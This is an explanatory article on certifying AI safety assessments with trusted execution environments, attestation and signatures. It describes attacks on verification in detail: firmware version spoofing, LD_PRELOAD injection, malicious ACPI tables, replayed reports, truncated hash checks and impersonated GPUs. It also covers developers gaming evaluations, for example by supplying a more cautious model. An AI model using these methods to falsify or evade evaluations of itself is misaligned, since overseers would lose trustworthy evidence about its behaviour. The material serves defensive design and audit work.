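# Trusted execution environments and cryptographic signatures for certifying AI safety assessments

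## What has to be proved, and the basic tools

A safety assessment tests how an AI model behaves. An assessor gives the model questions or tasks, grades its answers and reports a score. Certifying the assessment means attaching evidence to the score so that outsiders can check which model, questions and program produced it. In the technique described here, the evidence comes from trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are protected areas of a processor. A TEE shields the software inside it from whoever runs the machine and can prove what that software is. Cryptographic signatures then let outsiders check the proof and the score. The model and the test questions can stay secret throughout, as their owners usually require.

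*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on prompts from ToxicChat, a public collection of messages that people sent to chatbots. When compressed to 4 bits per parameter, the model gave unsafe answers in 2.4% of test cases on one machine set-up, and in 2.0% and 1.7% on two others. The researchers attributed this difference to random sampling of the answers. The uncompressed model gave unsafe answers in 2.6% of cases. None of these figures is wrong, so a developer publishing an outside assessor's results could report a rate as low as 1.7% or as high as 2.6% if it did not have to show which test it had chosen.

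A sceptical reader of the announcement cannot check:

- which model the assessor tested (the developer may have supplied a more cautious version than the one it sells);
- which questions and grading code produced the score, since a lenient grader turns unsafe answers into safe ones;
- whether anyone edited the score after the test;
- whether the developer had seen the questions and trained the model on them;
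- whether the model on sale is the one that the assessor tested.

Schnabl and colleagues observe that audits have so far dealt with such doubts through contracts and manual procedures. These methods work to the extent that the parties trust one another.

### Who distrusts whom

An assessment involves four parties. The developer owns the model, including its weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. The assessor owns the test. The host, often a cloud company, runs the machine on which the test takes place. The relying party is the regulator, business customer or ordinary user who depends on the result.

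| Party | What it holds | What it worries about |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model weights | The assessor or the host copies the weights |
| Assessor | The questions and the grading code | The developer trains on the questions or submits a special model; the host leaks the questions or interferes with the run |
| Host | The machine | Code from the other parties damages its systems |
| Relying party | Only the published result | Any of the others changed something, or developer and assessor agreed on a flattering score |

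One organisation can fill several of these roles. A developer that insists on testing in its own data centre is also the host, so the assessor's secret questions are on a machine controlled by the party with the most interest in reading them. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, raises the same concern about treaties between states, where parties that look separate may be one entity or may collude.

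Evidence can reduce this distrust without removing the need for judgement. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), a reference document for proofs of this kind, distinguishes trustworthiness, a quality of a system, from trust, a choice somebody makes about it. Cryptography supplies information about a system's trustworthiness, but the relying party still has to decide whether to trust it.

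### Hashes, codes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. H(*M*) denotes the hash of a file *M*. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the United States federal standard for signatures, lists two properties of a good hash function. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a hash fixed in advance, or two different inputs with the same hash. If a developer changes one weight out of eight billion, the hash changes. The developer can therefore publish the hash as a fingerprint of the model and keep the weights private.

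Hashes have three limits. They do not reflect similarity, so the compressed and uncompressed versions of Llama have unrelated hashes although they behave much alike. They also hide only what is hard to guess. Nobody can work back from a hash to a model's weights, but anyone could recover a hashed score by trying 0.0%, 0.1%, 0.2% and so on until one matched. Finally, a hash does not show who computed it, since anyone who has the file can do so.

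A message authentication code uses a secret key *k* that two parties share. The sender computes a short tag, *t* = MAC(*k*, *M*), and sends it with the message. The receiver recomputes the tag from the message that arrives. If the two tags match, the message came from someone who holds *k*, and nobody altered it in transit. Schnabl and colleagues use a related method, authenticated encryption, to send the model and the questions to the test machine; if someone tampers with the encrypted file, decryption fails. Because the key is shared, anyone who can check a tag can also make one. If the assessor and the developer share a key, a regulator cannot tell which of them wrote a tagged score.

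Digital signatures avoid this by using a key pair. The signer generates a private key *sk*, which it keeps secret, and a public key *pk*, which anyone may have. To sign, it computes σ = Sign(*sk*, H(*M*)). Anyone with the message, σ and *pk* can verify the signature by recomputing the hash and running Verify(*pk*, H(*M*), σ), which returns yes or no. A yes means that a holder of *sk* signed exactly this message. Since the verifier cannot produce signatures, it can also show one to a third party as evidence that the signer cannot easily disown, a property NIST calls non-repudiation. These guarantees hold only while *sk* stays secret, because anyone who steals it can sign in the owner's name and the forgeries will pass verification.

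### Whose key, and how old a statement

A verifier also has to know whose public key it is using. NIST gives the example of a person who generates a valid key pair, signs a message with it and claims that the President of the United States signed the message. The signature verifies even though the claim is false. A key certificate addresses this problem by linking a public key to its owner's identity in a file signed by an authority that has checked the identity. That authority may have a certificate from a higher authority, and so on up to a root key that the verifier already trusts.

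Chip makers such as Intel, AMD and Nvidia run chains of this kind for their processors. A verifier that holds the maker's root key can follow the chain down to the key of an individual chip, and so recognise a signature from genuine hardware. Without the chain, as Gloria Z remarks, the verifier knows only that some key signed something. (A result certificate, the end product of the whole technique, is a different thing from a key certificate. It is a signed record that binds a safety score to the hashes of the model, the test and the program that produced it.)

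A statement with a genuine signature can also be out of date. Suppose a machine signs a statement in March that it is running approved software, and the host replaces the software in April. The March statement will still verify in June. To prevent the host from reusing an old statement, which is called a replay, the verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, and accepts only a signed reply that contains it. This requires an extra exchange of messages. IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), a draft internet specification, describes one arrangement in which the relying party creates the nonce and passes it to a separate verifier, and another in which the relying party checks the nonce itself. A nonce shows freshness only to the party that chose it and to those who believe that party, and a result certificate that thousands of people read months later cannot contain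 a nonce from each of them.

### What the assessor's signature leaves open

With these tools the assessor in the opening case can already do better than a press release. It can compute the hashes of the model and the test, join them to the score, and publish

σ = Sign(*sk*, H(*h*_model ‖ *h*_test ‖ 2.4%)),

where *sk* is the assessor's private key and ‖ means that one string follows another. Nobody can now edit the score without invalidating the signature, and the assessor cannot deny having vouched for it.

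But the signing algorithm accepts any message. If the assessor had run no test and made up the number, the signature would still verify. An honest assessor can also sign a false statement. If the developer gave it access to the model only over the internet, the assessor never held the weights and had to take *h*_model from the developer. Adding hashes makes the statement more precise but no more likely to be true. The signature proves who vouches for the score, but readers must trust the assessor about how the score was produced. That may be enough for a reader who trusts the assessor and trusts that it had proper access.

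For everyone else, the signature has to come from a key that the host cannot use, and it has to cover a description of the software that the hardware itself recorded. Asking the host to confirm that it ran the right program does not help. In the talk *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, Bursell, the director of an industry consortium on the subject, imagines asking a colleague to run a program in a protected environment because he does not trust the colleague. The colleague replies that he has done so, but the reply is worthless because it comes from the person under suspicion.

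### Trusted execution environments

The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) gives the industry definition of a TEE. A TEE provides "a level of assurance" that unauthorised parties cannot view, add, remove or alter the data in use inside it, and cannot add, remove or alter the code. Unauthorised parties include the machine's owner and administrators, its operating system, other programs running on it, and the hypervisor, which is the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones.

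The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, explains how the shielding works. The processor reads encrypted data from the main memory and decrypts it with a key specific to the running program. The program works on the plain data inside the protected area, and the processor encrypts the data again when it leaves. The keys stay in the hardware, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data, although the pattern of memory accesses remains visible.

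Certifying an assessment requires a TEE that can give signed evidence of the software inside it, a feature the consortium treats as optional. ANSSI excludes ARM's TrustZone, a TEE common in phones, from its discussion because TrustZone lacks this feature.

An enclave is one running, protected instance inside a TEE, and enclaves come in two families. Intel's SGX protects a single program. The programmer splits an application into a trusted part, which runs in encrypted memory, and an untrusted part, which deals with the operating system. This limits the size of the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. But it also forces programmers to rebuild their applications, and SGX has had limited memory and lacked support for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that usually run AI models. Some frameworks avoid the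 rebuilding by loading an entire application and its supporting layers into the enclave, but in ANSSI's view this loses the benefit of a small trusted computing base.

Confidential virtual machines, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, enclose a complete virtual machine with its own operating system. They run existing software without changes and can hold much more data. That makes them the practical choice for language models, since even the compressed Llama of the opening case takes up about 4 gigabytes (eight billion parameters at half a byte each). But the relying party has to trust more software, and some of it may not come from the customer. ANSSI reports that cloud companies often insert their own start-up firmware, which customers cannot always inspect.

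Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a cloud variant of the virtual-machine approach. They acknowledge that everyone involved then has to trust Amazon's cloud division, AWS, as the maker of the protective hardware. AWS also rents out the machines, so a developer who wants protection from the host still has to trust the company that runs it.

### Secrecy and integrity

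A TEE offers secrecy and integrity, which the four parties need to different degrees. Secrecy keeps the weights from the assessor and the host, and the questions from the developer and the host. Integrity means that the stated program ran on the stated model and questions without interference. A relying party who only wants to trust the 2.4% needs just integrity. If the weights and questions were public, anyone with the hardware could rerun the test and get a similar score, allowing for random sampling, but keeping them secret prevents this check.

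Measures that strengthen integrity can weaken confidentiality. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on TEEs from several vendors, so that each relying party can use the result from the vendor it trusts. But this puts the model weights and test questions in several places, and a single broken TEE is enough to leak them.

Privacy and integrity depend on each other. Gloria Z points out that there is no privacy without integrity, because an altered program can send the protected data elsewhere even while the encryption works. Integrity also depends on secrecy, because an attacker who extracts the secret key with which a chip signs its statements can sign false ones.

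A TEE also can hide the test questions from the developer only once the data's owner has loaded them, so it cannot show that the developer had never seen them before. ToxicChat is public, so the developer in the opening case could have trained on it regardless of the hardware the assessor used.

### Evident, not impossible

TEEs and signatures generally make tampering detectable but do not prevent it. A dishonest host can still swap the model, rewrite the grading code or change the score. But a swapped model has a different hash, rewritten code changes the measurement (a hash of the software and configuration that the hardware records when it loads an enclave), and an edited score no longer matches its signature. A verifier will notice the tampering if it compares these values with the ones it expects, but not if it skips the comparison or has no expected values. The scheme also does not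 stop a host from switching off the machine before an unwelcome result comes out.

RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a short reference page, repeats one company's claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". The Confidential Computing Consortium claims less. It aims to make attacks economically or logically unviable, and says that there is no absolute security. It includes simple physical attacks, such as monitoring the connections between chips, in the technology's scope but excludes long, invasive work with electron microscopes, and it acknowledges that vendors set some of these limits differently. ANSSI reports that the hardware vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks from what they undertake to resist. It concludes that the technology makes attacks harder but is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts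 a targeted, active attack. This weakness matters for safety certificates because a developer that hosts its own test employs the administrators and also has the strongest motive to change the score.

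## How a chip vouches for the software it runs

A signature that the host cannot forge requires a private key that the host never holds. Chip makers provide one by burning secret numbers into each processor at the factory. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google and several partners on testing a secret model with secret questions, explains that the chip derives a private key from these numbers and that the manufacturer vouches for the matching public key through its chain of certificates. Trust in the signature therefore also depends on how carefully the manufacturer handles the keys that sign those certificates.

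Remote attestation is the procedure in which a machine uses such a key to show a distant party what software it has started.

AMD also ties the key to the version of the chip's firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip itself. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper on a service that summarises private messages with AI inside TEEs, describes the method. The chip combines its secret with the version numbers of all its updatable components, roughly

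signing key = KDF(chip secret, component versions),

where KDF is a function that turns a secret into keys. An update therefore gives the chip a new key. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), a security company's audit of the same service, adds that firmware can derive the keys of older versions but not those of newer ones. A chip that runs old firmware with a known hole cannot produce the signature of a patched chip.

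### Measuring one stage at a time

A computer starts in stages. A small program in read-only memory loads a bootloader, the bootloader loads the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel starts the applications. In measured boot, each stage hashes, or "measures", the next one before handing over control, so the read-only program measures the bootloader, which then measures the kernel. Birkholz and colleagues call this layered attestation. A list drawn up by the last stage would be useless, because a malicious kernel could leave itself off.

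The hashes accumulate in a register that software can extend but cannot overwrite:

*R*_new = H(*R*_old ‖ H(component)).

Suppose the register starts at zero and the machine loads a bootloader, a kernel and a test program. The register then takes the values

*R*₁ = H(0 ‖ H(bootloader)), *R*₂ = H(*R*₁ ‖ H(kernel)), *R*₃ = H(*R*₂ ‖ H(test program)).

If the host swaps the kernel, *R*₂ changes, and so does *R*₃. Software in the new kernel can't undo this change, because the bootloader recorded the kernel's hash before running it. Restoring the expected value would require finding an input that produces a hash fixed in advance, which a good hash function makes infeasible. The order of loading also affects the result. A verifier with a list of the component hashes can repeat the calculation and check whether it gives the same value, so the list needs no protection.

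Nothing measures the first stage. Trust in it comes from the manufacturer, whose word replaces a measurement.

Confidential virtual machines shorten this chain, because the hardware or the vendor's own firmware hashes the initial contents of the virtual machine's memory. AMD calls the result the launch digest. Intel's TDX keeps a similar measurement and adds four registers, which software extends by the formula above as further components load. In Meta's service, the launch digest covers the firmware, the kernel, the kernel's start-up arguments and a small temporary file system used during start-up. The temporary file system contains the expected hash of the main file system and checks the main file system against it before use, so the launch digest indirectly fixes the main file system as well. A program in the main file system then checks the application packages and the records that Meta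 published about them.

### From a nonce to a signed QUOTE

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) trace an attestation request through Intel TDX in their paper on *PAL*M*, a system for proving facts about how a language model was trained or tested.

1. The verifier sends a nonce. Software in the virtual machine puts it into REPORTDATA, a 64-byte field for data of the software's choice. Usually the field holds a hash of the nonce together with a public key that the software has just generated.
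2. The virtual machine calls the TDX module, the Intel software that manages protected virtual machines. The processor produces a TDREPORT, which contains the measurements of the virtual machine and of the TDX module as well as REPORTDATA. It adds a message authentication code.
3. The host's hypervisor passes the TDREPORT to the quoting enclave, a special program from Intel that runs in an SGX enclave on the same machine.
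4. The quoting enclave checks the authentication code. If the code is correct, the enclave turns the TDREPORT into a QUOTE, which carries a digital signature that the verifier can trace to Intel through a chain of certificates.

Only the processor has the key for a TDREPORT's authentication code, so nobody outside the machine can check the report, but anyone can check the signature on a QUOTE. Without the authentication code, the untrusted host's hypervisor, which passes the report to the quoting enclave, could alter the measurements before the enclave signed them. Because TDX relies on SGX for this signing, a weakness in SGX that exposes the quoting enclave's key also undermines TDX.

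Including a public key in REPORTDATA ties the report to a conversation. The verifier can encrypt a message to that key and know that only the measured virtual machine can read it. The same field can hold the hash of a safety result.

AMD's SEV-SNP takes fewer steps. A small separate processor on the chip calculates the launch digest and signs the attestation report with the version-dependent key, so it needs no quoting enclave. In Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, the Nitro hypervisor measures the enclave and issues the report. The certificates lead to a root key that belongs to AWS, the cloud company, whereas with TDX or SEV-SNP the root key belongs to the chip maker.

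### Who judges the evidence

Few regulators will want to parse a QUOTE, so the RATS architecture of Birkholz and colleagues separates producing evidence from judging it. Its roles fit a safety assessment as follows.

| RATS role | Task | In a safety assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The machine that runs the test |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's hardware | Intel, AMD or Nvidia |
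| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | Whoever builds the test software or rebuilds it |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the expected measurements and issues a verdict | An auditor, or software that the relying party runs |
| Relying party | Decides what to do with the verdict | A regulator, customer or user |

A relying party can get the verdict in two ways. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to a verifier, receives a verdict and shows it to anyone who asks. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the raw evidence and sends it to a verifier it chooses. The passport model suits a safety certificate with thousands of readers, but they all then depend on one verifier. A regulator with reason to doubt that verifier would prefer the background-check model.

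The architecture lets one organisation hold any combination of these roles, but some combinations leave the evidence with little value. If the developer supplies the expected measurements and also runs the verifier, a match shows only that the developer's machine ran what the developer had announced. Trask and colleagues avoid this by having each participant verify the report independently before sending any data, so nobody has to accept another party's verdict or rely on a central service.

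Chantasantitam and colleagues' design lets people check the evidence months after a test, when they can no longer send a nonce of their own. An initiator, who need not be the eventual verifier, requests the operation, sends the nonce and keeps the signed evidence for others to examine. Later readers must trust that the nonce was fresh, but they can check the measurements and the signature themselves.

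The parties also need a common way to publish expected measurements. The format for this, the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest, was still a draft in March 2026, according to the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*.

### What the verifier has to check

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks. The signature must verify under the chip maker's chain of certificates, the measurement must match a reference value that the verifier trusts, and the nonce must be fresh. If all three pass, the verifier has evidence that the machine launched the approved software in a genuine TEE.

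Trask and colleagues add a check for a minimum firmware version. Without it, an attacker can pass every other check by using a genuine chip whose old firmware has a published flaw. The verifier must also check whether the issuer has revoked any certificate in the chain, and whether the host has switched on settings such as debugging, which lets the host look inside the virtual machine.

Meta's engineers got several of these routine-sounding checks wrong in Private Processing, a well-funded product. Meta is the host, and the user's phone is the verifier that must detect a dishonest Meta employee. A safety assessment in a developer's own data centre is similar, because the developer is the host and the verifier must detect dishonesty by its staff. Before Private Processing launched, Trail of Bits spent twelve weeks auditing it and found 28 issues, of which it rated eight high in severity, four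 medium, four low and twelve informational.

WhatsApp's firmware check was among the failures because it compared the minimum version with a number from the attestation report, which the firmware itself fills in. Trail of Bits describes how an insider could exploit this by obtaining an AMD chip with old firmware, using a known flaw to load malicious firmware, and having it report the latest version. The chip would still sign with the old version's key, and AMD's certificate for that key would list the old version, but WhatsApp never compared the certificate's version with the reported one. Meta now reads the version from the certificate, which compromised firmware cannot alter.

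WhatsApp also sent no nonce, so a virtual machine could reuse one attestation report for any number of conversations. An attacker who broke into a single machine once and copied its private key could impersonate it from then on, without the protected hardware. Attacks on a computer's memory are often noisy and unreliable, which makes them hard to sustain against a live service, but without a nonce the attacker only had to succeed once, on a machine bought for the purpose and kept out of sight. Meta now produces a new report for each connection and includes in it a random number from the phone's opening message.

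Even a correct and fresh report did not show where the machine was. WhatsApp accepted any genuine AMD chip, including chips whose signing keys researchers had extracted and posted online. AMD was still issuing certificates for those chips, valid for seven years. Meta responded by publishing the identities of its authorised machines in an external log. It considers this sufficient for now, although Trail of Bits lists the problem as only partly resolved. Birkholz and colleagues anticipate the problem and suggest that a verifier may trust a list of particular devices instead of everything a manufacturer has made, because whoever physically holds a device can attack it. An assessor could likewise record the identities of the test machines before the test begins.

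### Rebuilding the software

A measurement is a hash, so nobody can tell what the software does by reading it. If the verifier gets the reference value from the host, a match shows only that the enclave is running some fixed piece of software. To link the measurement to source code that can be inspected, someone independent has to build the program from that code and get the same hash.

Ordinary builds of the same source code rarely produce identical files. Compilers often insert the date, folder names from the builder's machine or other incidental details, and a different version of one library changes the result. Comparing hashes shows whether two programs differ but not how, so it cannot distinguish a changed timestamp from a back door. For a reproducible build, the publisher fixes the version of every tool and component, strips out dates and paths, and releases the source with instructions.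 Anyone who follows them should get an identical file, bit for bit.

Not every relying party has to rebuild the software. Trask and colleagues point out that all honest rebuilders arrive at the same value, so a single published mismatch is enough to expose a substitution. An assessor who wants to keep the grading code secret can let a trusted auditor rebuild it, but relying parties must then trust the auditor too.

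Trail of Bits found that Meta could not offer this assurance. Meta's engineers compiled the start-up firmware by hand and kept it in internal storage, from which the system fetched it. The audit describes an attack in which a single engineer replaces this firmware with a version that compares only the first 4 bytes of each expected hash, instead of all 32. This version behaves normally in every test, and its measurement enters Meta's public records along with a legitimate update. The engineer then creates malicious start-up files until one has a hash that begins with the right 4 bytes. This takes about 2³² (4.3 billion) attempts, which an ordinary computer can manage, whereas matching all 32 bytes would take about 2²⁵⁶.

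Every attestation would succeed under this attack, because the altered firmware's measurement has become the reference value. Trail of Bits judged it highly unlikely that anyone, including Meta's other security engineers, would ever discover such a change. Meta has since introduced automatic builds that record where each program came from and says it is working towards reproducibility, but the finding remains partly resolved. Although provenance records help Meta control its own staff, outsiders still have to trust Meta that the measurement matches the source code.

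Third parties cannot rebuild Intel's and AMD's lowest-level firmware because the companies do not publish its source. Trask and colleagues consider this tolerable for two reasons. First, the relying party already has to trust the vendor, whose keys sign the report. Second, all customers receive the same firmware, so a cloud company cannot prepare a special version for one victim. The second reason is weaker when one of the parties is a state that might pressure the vendor.

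### What the measurement leaves out

Rebuilding the software shows what the measured files contain, but not what the host supplies separately. For example, a test program might accept a start-up argument that limits it to the first hundred questions. If the hardware measures the program but not its arguments, the host can leave out the difficult questions without changing the measurement. The host could also use an unmeasured configuration file to change the model's standing instructions, since a model told to refuse every doubtful request will score better on a safety test.

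Two of the most serious findings in the WhatsApp audit were of this type. The virtual machine read its configuration from a disk image that the host supplied and the launch digest did not cover. One file on the disk set environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start. On Linux, a variable named LD_PRELOAD makes a program load whatever library it names before any others. An insider could place malicious code on the disk, disguised as one of the expected data files, and name it in that variable. The code would run with full privileges inside the enclave, and the phone would still receive the correct measurement. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that Meta now rejects dangerous variables and allows only a small set of characters in the rest.

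The other finding concerned ACPI tables, which describe a machine's hardware to the operating system. In a virtual machine, the hypervisor supplies these tables. They can contain small programs that the operating system runs while starting, and those programs can read and write memory. Trail of Bits wrote a table for an imaginary device and had it store a recognisable value at a chosen address inside the protected machine. The value was there after start-up, but the launch digest had not changed, because the tables are not part of the initial memory that the hardware hashes. Meta replaced its start-up firmware with a version that checks the tables.

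The feature flags in an AMD report list the conditions under which the virtual machine may run, such as whether the host may debug it, move it to another machine or attach certain memory devices. These settings are separate from the launch digest, so the software can have the right measurement and still run under weak protection. WhatsApp refused debugging and migration but did not check several other settings, some of which make physical attacks easier. Meta answered that its current kernel did not support the remaining settings.

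A hash can also cover the right files and still fail to detect a swap. Meta hashed a folder of model files or instructions by taking the files' contents in alphabetical order of their names, but left out the names themselves. Trail of Bits gives the example of a folder with one instruction for long conversations and another for short ones. By renaming the files while keeping the contents in the same order, an insider could make the system use the short instruction for long conversations without changing the hash. For a safety certificate, this could mean that the model tested is an unused file in the folder the developer submitted. The audit rated the problem low in severity, and Meta left it unresolved on the grounds that such folders contain no executable code and that internal controls limit the risk. That reasoning applies less well to a certificate that relies on the hash to prove the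 model's identity than to a service meant to keep messages private.

A failed check did not always stop the software from running. When Trail of Bits altered a data file, the program that compared such files with Meta's published records reported an error and stopped, but the main service started anyway. Meta fixed this flaw. Tests with valid files never reveal it, so Trail of Bits recommends tests that deliberately supply wrong ones.

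#### Changes after launch

A measurement describes software only as it was when loaded. Trask and colleagues mention an enclave that allows remote logins, where an administrator can wait until the outside party has received the signed hash, then log in and change the program. The measured software itself has to prevent this, so an enclave for safety tests needs an operating system without remote login and programs that can send data only to destinations the parties have agreed on. Anyone reviewing the source code should look for security gaps like these as carefully as for errors in the test.

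Measurements of software that loads later also depend on the security of the base system. Meta asked Trail of Bits about a new design in which applications run in containers, separate compartments inside one virtual machine, each with its own measurement. The auditors warned that a malicious application that broke out of its container could produce reports with false container measurements. The hardware's measurement of the base system would still be correct, but the base system measures the containers, so those measurements could no longer be trusted once an attacker controlled it. Meta's current white paper describes a design of this kind.

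Data on disk is exposed as well. Trail of Bits has disclosed flaws in confidential computing systems that use LUKS2, a common Linux format for disk encryption, which let someone with access to the disks read and modify their contents. Chantasantitam and colleagues treat the disk as untrusted. When a dataset fits into protected memory, their system hashes it once on loading, since nobody outside can change it afterwards. Many training sets are too large for this, such as the Pile, which exceeds 800 gigabytes. Training programs read its records from disk in random order, and the host could supply one version during hashing and another during use. The system therefore measures each record as the program reads it, using a hash whose final value does not depend on the order of the records.

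Trail of Bits concludes that the WhatsApp findings were gaps in implementation, not flaws in the idea of a TEE, and expects other developers to make the same mistakes. Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues, partly fixed four, and left eight unresolved, all of low or informational severity. Trail of Bits' 2026 article describes the vulnerabilities that compromised the privacy model as patched, but its full report lists two of the eight high-severity findings, on machine identity and reproducible builds, as only partly resolved. Both matter for safety certificates because they concern what an outsider can verify without trusting the operator.

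### Extending the boundary to the GPU

A large language model runs mostly on a GPU, outside the processor that protects the virtual machine. Without further measures, the model's weights and the questions put to it would leave encrypted memory in readable form, and the host could interfere with the calculation. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU of the Hopper generation, has a confidential mode designed to prevent both.

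Meta describes how its service checks a GPU. Before the GPU runs any of its firmware, a fixed part of the chip checks that Nvidia has signed all of it, and the GPU measures the firmware as it starts. The virtual machine then requests a signed attestation report from the GPU, compares it with reference values from Nvidia, and shuts down if anything differs. Otherwise, Nvidia's driver inside the virtual machine agrees on keys with the GPU and encrypts all data passing between them. Confidential mode also disables debugging connections and performance counters that could reveal information to the host.

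Data is encrypted until it reaches the GPU, but the H100's own memory holds it unencrypted. Meta relies on the chip's compact packaging and the memory's speed to discourage anyone from tapping the memory. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude such attacks, along with the physical swapping of GPUs, from the threats their system is meant to resist.

RATS calls a machine whose parts each produce evidence a composite device, in which a lead attester collects evidence from the other parts. Here the virtual machine is the lead attester. In Meta's service it also verifies the GPU, so the phone does not examine the GPU's report directly, but trusts the GPU because the software that checks it has been measured. Chantasantitam and colleagues instead include the GPU's report in the final evidence, so that a later verifier can examine it. This suits a safety assessment better, because if Nvidia later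 discovers a flaw in a firmware version, readers can tell which certificates it affects.

Skipping the check defeats the purpose of confidential mode. At the time of the audit, Meta's virtual machines turned the mode on but never verified a report from the GPU. Trail of Bits explains that an insider could have attached a device that imitated a GPU in confidential mode, recorded all the data and passed it to a real GPU in ordinary mode. The answers would still have been correct, so users would have had no sign of the interception. Meta fixed this before launch.

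#### What the protection costs

Reports on the overhead of confidential computing often combine figures that measure different things. Trask and colleagues give an overhead of less than 5% for the H100 set-up in their pilot, but they take the figure from a 2023 publication by Apsey and colleagues, not from their own test. Chantasantitam and colleagues measured an overhead of less than 11% for common operations on an H100 with Intel TDX. Their baseline was the same work in the same confidential environment, so the 11% covers the additional measurements and signatures but not confidential mode itself.

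If both upper limits applied to the same job, a test that takes 100 minutes on an unprotected machine would take up to about 117 minutes (100 × 1.05 × 1.11). This estimate is rough because the figures come from different set-ups. Much of the slowdown in confidential mode comes from encrypting and decrypting data at both ends of the link between processor and GPU, so a job that loads a model once and then calculates for a long time slows down less than one that constantly moves data back and forth. For a safety test that runs for hours, an overhead of this size is unlikely to determine whether anyone uses the technique.

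### Several GPUs and whole racks

The largest models do not fit on one GPU. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each needs 140 gigabytes, while an H100 usually has 80 gigabytes of memory. Operators therefore divide the model among several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over NVLink, Nvidia's fast direct connection between GPUs. Those results can reveal much about the model and the questions users ask it.

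NVLink traffic between Hopper GPUs is unencrypted. Meta still uses several GPUs for some tasks, arguing that the speed of the connection and the lack of commercial equipment for tapping it reduce the risk. That argument depends on how difficult an attack is today, and it is weaker when the attacker owns the building and has months to prepare. An assessor who tests a large model on H100s in the developer's data centre should treat the links between GPUs as exposed.

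Vendors now offer multi-GPU protection, which earlier hardware lacked. According to Meta, the Blackwell generation supports encrypted NVLink, and the company is evaluating such hardware as it becomes available. In January 2026 Nvidia announced that its next system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, would extend confidential computing to a whole rack of 72 GPUs, including the processors and the links between them. The published pilots lag behind this hardware. Trask and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on a single H100, and Chantasantitam and colleagues also used the H100.

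A rack also has more parts to verify. Birkholz and colleagues describe a large network router built from several cabinets, where one main unit collects evidence from the others and presents it to an outside verifier. In a rack of GPUs, the evidence has to cover every GPU, every processor and the switches that connect them. Meta's software already accepts only specific versions of the switch firmware. The verifier must also confirm that no device is missing from the evidence, because a device that hasn't attested can still receive data from those that have.

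## Signing a safety result and publishing it

An attestation report identifies the software that a machine started but contains no safety score, so the score still has to be included in a statement that the host cannot forge. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to oversee AI models in use, covers three vendors' commercial evaluation services, including Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, and finds that none signs its results cryptographically. Readers of such results have to trust the developer to report them honestly and completely.

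### Getting the score into a signed statement

Suppose a test program has run inside an enclave and counted 12 unsafe answers in 500. The free field in an Intel report has room for two 256-bit hashes, but not for a full account of the test. The program therefore writes the details into a record and hashes it:

*d* = H(*h*_model ‖ *h*_test ‖ *h*_config ‖ result ‖ nonce),

where *h*_config is the hash of the settings, such as the model's standing instructions and how much randomness its answers contain. The program puts *d* into the free field and requests an attestation report. The hardware's signature then covers both *d* and the measurement of the program that computed it. Together, the record and the report form the result certificate.

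Direct binding of this kind goes back to *Laminator* (Duddu, Gunn and Asokan, 2024), a system for small models that runs in Intel's SGX enclaves. A Python script in the enclave loads the model and the test set, hashes both, and computes the model's accuracy. It writes the hashes and the accuracy into a short text formatted as a model card, the fact sheet that developers publish with a model. The hash of this text goes into the report's free field. The enclave's measurement covers the script and the libraries it uses.

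Laminator's verifier also checks whether a program has permission to certify a given property. It keeps a list that pairs each approved measurement with a template for the text. A program approved for measuring accuracy can fill in an accuracy figure, but the verifier rejects its output if it claims the model is fair. Scores have to appear as text because computers can round decimal numbers differently, which would cause verification problems.

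The format of the record also affects security. If the program joined its numbers without separators, 12 unsafe answers in 500 would become "12500", and so would 1 unsafe answer in 2,500. The two records would have the same hash, so a developer could present a rate of 2.4% as 0.04% under a valid signature. Labelled fields, as in Laminator's text, or fixed-length fields prevent this.

*CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) instead signs results with an attested key. A controller program runs in an SGX enclave, and a confidential virtual machine runs the tests. When the controller starts, it generates a key pair and puts the hash of the public key into the free field of its attestation report. It then starts the virtual machine, checks its attestation, and sends it the model and the test code. The test code runs without network access and can write only to an output folder. The virtual machine returns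 the hashes of the code, inputs and outputs to the controller, which signs them with its private key.

To check the certificate, a reader first verifies the controller's report and compares its measurement with the reference value. The reader then confirms that the report contains the hash of the public key, uses that key to verify the signature on the record, and compares the hashes in the record with the expected ones. In one trial on an H100 in Microsoft's cloud, Akkus and Rimac certified the score of a small language model, SmolLM-135M, on the GPQA question set. The run took 65 minutes and produced a 25-kilobyte certificate. The certificate also records estimates of where the computation took place and how much energy it used, which nobody could measure afterwards.

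Readers can check either kind of certificate after the enclave has shut down. With an attested key, a single report covers any number of results, so the enclave can sign thousands of them without using the hardware each time. But anyone who copies the key out of the enclave can sign invented results on any computer, much as an attacker could have impersonated WhatsApp's service with a reused report. With direct binding, each result needs its own report, so an attacker who breaks into an enclave has to keep control of it to continue forging results.

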